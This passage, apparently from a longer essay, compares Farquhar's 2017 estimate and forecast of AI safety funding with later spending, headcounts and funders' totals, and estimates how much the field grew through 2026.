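*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a narrower definition, with fairness and explainability in categories of their own. It used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. The model classed 9 of the 2019 papers (0.3%) as AI safety, and 999 of the 2026 papers (8.3%). The 2026 figures cover only two of the conferences, because the third had not yet taken place.

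The project also searched the safety papers for links to known safety organisations and funders, which is fairly close to Farquhar's test. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16%) did. The search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change the result much. Safety organisations publish a lot of their work outside conferences, so their share of all safety research is likely to be higher. But a count restricted to recognised safety organisations and their grantees would now miss most of the AI safety papers at these conferences.

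## How its conclusions and forecast compare with later funding

Farquhar concluded that funding for non-technical work had not kept up with the growth of the field. He thought the likely reason was that the route into such work is harder to specify and improve than the route into technical research. His own figures support the conclusion for 2015 but not for 2016:

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
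|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical spending ($m) | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| Non-technical spending ($m) | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.90 | 3.43 |
| Non-technical share | 46% | 28% | 29% | 38% |
| Growth in technical spending | | 147% | 98% | 21% |
| Growth in non-technical spending | | 16% | 104% | 81% |

The lag in non-technical spending arose entirely in 2015, when nearly all the growth was at MIRI and the companies. In 2016 non-technical spending grew slightly faster than technical spending. Farquhar expected it to pull well ahead in 2017, though $0.95m of that year's expected increase depended on the new centres at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon.

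His narrower claim, that strategy budgets grew more slowly than the rest, is better supported, but his growth figure doesn't match his own table. He wrote that they grew by about 20% in 2016, while the table shows 61%. He may have been thinking of the previous year, when they grew by 16%, or he may have excluded SAIRC because it had started only late in 2015. Without SAIRC, strategy spending grew by 25%, from $0.80m to $1.00m. Strategy grew more slowly than the field on any of these figures, and its share of the total fell from 28% to 23%. Non-technical work as a whole grew about as fast as the field in 2016 only because spending on ethics, outreach and rationality training rose from nothing to $0.40m.

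Later headcounts suggest that non-technical work eventually caught up. McAleese estimated that 300 FTEs worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and 100 on non-technical work. For 2025 he estimated 600 and 500, which raises the non-technical share from 25% to 45%. Some of that rise probably comes from better counting. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 non-technical FTEs on his 2025 list, so either their non-technical staff nearly tripled in three years or his first estimate missed many of them. The list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which do a lot of the near-term policy work that Farquhar excluded.

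Many of the new staff work for government bodies. McAleese counted 85 non-technical FTEs at the European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, none of which existed in 2017. The non-technical share of funding is probably below 45%, because AI companies pay their technical researchers so much.

### The 2017 forecast

MIRI and FHI made up 43% of Farquhar's forecast for 2017, and both later published figures for the year. MIRI spent just below $2.1m, according to its *2017 in review* (2018). Farquhar's two entries for MIRI add up to $2.08m, which is almost exactly right, but partly by luck, because his budget figure of $2.00m was a little low and counting the FLI grant twice made up most of the difference. The forecast would have looked too high in December, when MIRI (2017) expected to spend about $1.9m.

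Farquhar forecast $1.80m for FHI, including SAIRC. In the middle of the year, FHI (2017) expected to spend about £1.3m on all its work, including research on biological risks. That was about $1.6m at the exchange rate in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), so his forecast was probably at least $0.2m too high. SAIRC may have spent some of its money in Cambridge, outside FHI's budget, which would narrow the gap. FHI's £1.3m for the whole institute also matches the $1.30m that Farquhar entered for FHI without SAIRC. He took that number from a conversation and may have mistaken pounds for dollars, then added SAIRC a second time, but the match could be a coincidence.

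Farquhar's figures for two small groups were too low because he counted little beyond their Future of Life Institute grants. He forecast about $20,000 for AI Impacts, which had a budget of about $60,000. He put the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's AI work at about $30,000, while the institute spent about $117,000 on all the risks it studied.

The remaining 57% of the forecast is much harder to check. It includes $2.10m for the companies and $1.50m for the three new centres, the part Farquhar was least sure of. Universities rarely publish accounts for a single centre, so it is unclear how much CHAI spent in 2017.

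### The $30m grant to OpenAI

A month after Farquhar's article was published, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a $30m grant to OpenAI, more than three times what he expected the whole field to spend that year. The grant does not refute his forecast, because it was to last three years, at $10m a year, and was general support that OpenAI could spend on any of its work. Most of that work was then on advancing AI research, according to Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy. The grant also began a partnership in which Open Philanthropy's executive director joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety and governance work.

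For OpenAI, Farquhar counted only safety researchers, at $0.45m for 2017. If OpenAI had spent a fifth of the grant's first $10m on safety, its figure would have risen to $2m and the field's total to about $10.6m. The grant is therefore a reason to suspect that his OpenAI forecast, which he left unchanged from 2016, was too low, but not to think that the field spent $30m.

Other grants that year show the same gap between commitments and spending. Open Philanthropy promised about $35.7m to OpenAI, MIRI and FHI, almost four times Farquhar's forecast for the whole field. FHI planned to put £1m of its £1.62m into reserves. MIRI raised $5.85m in 2017, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency, and spent just over a third of the total that year.

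### The funding cliff that Farquhar feared

Farquhar said almost nothing about 2018 except that the FLI projects and FHI's existing grants would end that year, "potentially creating a funding cliff". On his figures, FLI money would pay for about $2m of work in 2017, including SAIRC, which was more than a fifth of the field's spending. He noted that FLI had announced a second round of grants and that the MIT Media Lab had announced a $27m centre with no detailed plans. In a footnote he advised donors not to pass up time-limited opportunities to save for the cliff, because other funding might become available.

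That was good advice, because other money did turn up. Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant was to raise FHI's unrestricted reserves from about £327,000 to £1.327m, and by the middle of the year FHI expected its funds to last until early 2020. MIRI increased its spending from $2.1m in 2017 to about $3.5m in 2018. *Timeline of AI safety* lists two new funders that began in 2017: the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which made grants with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a project of CEA.

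Funding for the two largest non-profit and academic groups therefore did not drop sharply. It is less clear what happened to the small university projects, because a professor whose $60,000 a year from FLI ran out in 2018 could have stopped working on AI safety without visibly changing the totals.

AI safety did suddenly lose funding in 2022, but nobody could have predicted the cause from a grant schedule. The FTX Future Fund, which drew its money from a cryptocurrency exchange, gave about $32m to AI safety between February and August. It closed in November when the exchange went bankrupt, and some recipients had to return money. Even this loss did not cause a lasting fall in funding. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) shows that grants from effective altruist donors declined after 2022, but one reader traced the decline to global health and found that other fields were stable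 or growing.

### What happened to the suggestions

Farquhar tentatively suggested developing senior researchers for practical safety work, helping academic centres recruit, building a route into strategy work and considering more outreach. Much of this later happened, but there is little evidence that his article caused it.

Farquhar's first suggestion concerned the "Concrete Problems" agenda, a 2016 list of practical safety problems in machine learning by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. MIRI's agenda was still the largest coherent research programme, and Farquhar wanted more researchers who could lead their own groups on other approaches. McAleese's 2025 list includes eleven university groups under a named professor that began in 2018 or later, though one has since closed. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", runs a group at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy recommended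 $2.59m over three years for his lab's computing alone, which is more per year than Farquhar expected all of CHAI to spend in 2017.

MIRI's share of the research shrank. In 2017 it cut back its agenda closest to mainstream machine learning. It had found that agenda less tractable than its other work, and the researchers on it moved to other things. By 2025 only about 8 of the 620 technical FTEs in McAleese's count worked at groups he classed under agent foundations, MIRI's old speciality.

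Farquhar wrote that two academic centres, CHAI and one Yoshua Bengio was planning, deserved help with hiring. Open Philanthropy gave CHAI another $11m in 2021, about twice its launch grant and again over five years. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an early CHAI researcher, now leads one of the eleven newer groups, at MIT. Bengio started LawZero in 2025, but as a non-profit rather than an academic centre.

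The nearest thing to a direct link with the article is in strategy work. In mid-2017, 80,000 Hours published a career guide to AI policy and strategy by Miles Brundage, a researcher at FHI. In its update for that quarter, FHI noted that Farquhar's overview had highlighted slow growth in strategy work, and in the next sentence that the guide aimed to bring more people into it. Farquhar was also on FHI's staff at the time, so he and Brundage may well have discussed the problem, but FHI did not say that the article had prompted the guide.

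Farquhar had suggested a PhD or master's course at an existing institution, but much of the later investment in training went elsewhere. BlueDot Impact, which began in 2022 as a training organisation for AI safety, has raised $71m in total, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Jobs in strategy also became easier to find. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which McAleese dates to 2018, had 40 full-time-equivalent staff by 2025, more than any other non-governmental organisation on his non-technical list.

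Outreach took the longest to grow. Farquhar thought organisations were avoiding it for fear of framing the issue badly, and that someone might usefully fill the gap "over the next year or two". Of the 79 FTEs that McAleese classed as advocacy in 2025, 51 worked at groups that started or turned to advocacy in 2022 or later. Some of this caution remained in 2026, when the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a large AI safety funder backed mainly by Tallinn, told applicants that it did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse".

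### Later estimates of the field's funding

Several people have estimated AI safety funding since 2017, each counting something different. Ben Todd estimated 2019 funding in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much the world spent on reducing AI risk in 2020. McAleese added up grants from the main funders and separately estimated what companies spent on their safety teams. The most recent figures come from the funding platform Manifund and from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

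| Year | Amount | What it counts | Spending or commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9.09m | Farquhar: explicit AI safety work at non-profits, universities and companies | Spending (forecast) |
| 2019 | $40m | 80,000 Hours: donors who identify with effective altruism | Mostly commitments, averaged over three years |
| 2020 | $10m–$50m | Ord: work on reducing AI risk | Spending |
| 2023 | About $80m | McAleese: Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund | Commitments |
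| Around 2023 | $32m | McAleese: safety teams at four companies | Spending |
| 2024 | $168m | Coefficient Giving: technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Commitments |
| 2025 | $351m | Coefficient Giving: the same areas | Commitments |
| 2025 | About $566m | Manifund: sum of all listed funders | Mostly commitments |
| 2026 | Over $1bn | Coefficient Giving: the same areas | Commitments (expected) |
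| 2026 | About $1.85bn | Manifund: sum of all listed funders | Mixture of targets and estimates |

The figures in the table were calculated differently, so the change from the first row to the last is not a reliable trend. Todd, for example, averaged Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, because many of them cover three years or more, and added a rough guess for other donors. Unless he removed the OpenAI grant in what he called minor adjustments, it accounts for $10m of his $40m, far more than Farquhar counted for OpenAI. Without the grant, his figure would be about $30m. Todd's figure also excludes work that companies funded themselves.

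The recent figures depend just as much on definitions. McAleese put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at $46m for 2023, while the foundation's own figure for 2024 is $168m. Its giving grew, but the 2024 figure also includes security and fieldbuilding (efforts to bring more people and organisations into the field). Totals for 2025 also differ. Coefficient Giving, as the foundation is now called, reports $351m for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Its public database lists $324m for its main AI fund, and Manifund reaches $409m by adding a second fund for catastrophic risks.

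The rows in Manifund's list overlap because some funders give money to others. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which now also makes grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund contributed about $2m to Lightcone Commons, a joint grant round for several donors. These overlaps are small, since leaving out BlueDot, Lightcone Commons and Manifund altogether would lower the 2026 sum by $64m. The OpenAI Foundation's $250m is a bigger problem, because it is Manifund's estimate for a programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants. The $100m for another funder, Macroscopic, covers all its interests, including animal welfare.

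Manifund's Trace, a database of individual grants, listed $2.8bn of AI safety funding when it launched in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace*, and $3.5bn by 1 November. Both totals include rough estimates for money that funders had not reported, so the actual amount remains uncertain.

### How much the field has grown

McAleese's figure for companies is the most comparable to those in Farquhar's table, because both multiplied the number of safety staff by a cost per person. Farquhar forecast $2.10m for 2017, and McAleese estimated $32m a year, with a range of $19m to $54m. That is about a fifteenfold rise in roughly six years. Part of the rise comes from a higher cost per person, which McAleese assumed was $600,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, twice Farquhar's figure. The teams also grew from about 7 FTEs to between 25 and 95.

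Coefficient Giving's commitments can be roughly converted into yearly spending by assuming that it pays them out in equal yearly parts, starting in the year it makes them. Its recent grants to two research organisations, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, run for two and three years. Spread over five years, the commitments from 2024 and 2025 alone would have funded about $104m of work in 2025, more than eleven times Farquhar's forecast for the entire field in 2017. Spread over three years, they would have funded $173m, or nineteen times the forecast. If it commits the $1bn expected for 2026, the same calculation gives between $304m and $506m for this year, or 33 to 56 times the forecast.

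These multiples leave out every other funder, the companies' own teams and anything Coefficient Giving committed before 2024, all of which would raise them. But Farquhar would not have counted everything the foundation now funds, especially in security. If only half the money met his definition, the rise by 2026 would still be 17 to 28 times. The exact figure is uncertain, but spending has clearly grown more than tenfold since 2017.

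AI safety funding has probably not kept doubling every year, as Farquhar's table showed it doing in 2016. At that rate it would have reached $6.7bn in 2026, more than three times the total of Manifund's list. Spending on the companies' own teams would have to account for most of the difference. A rise of 33 to 56 times over nine years is growth of about 50% a year.
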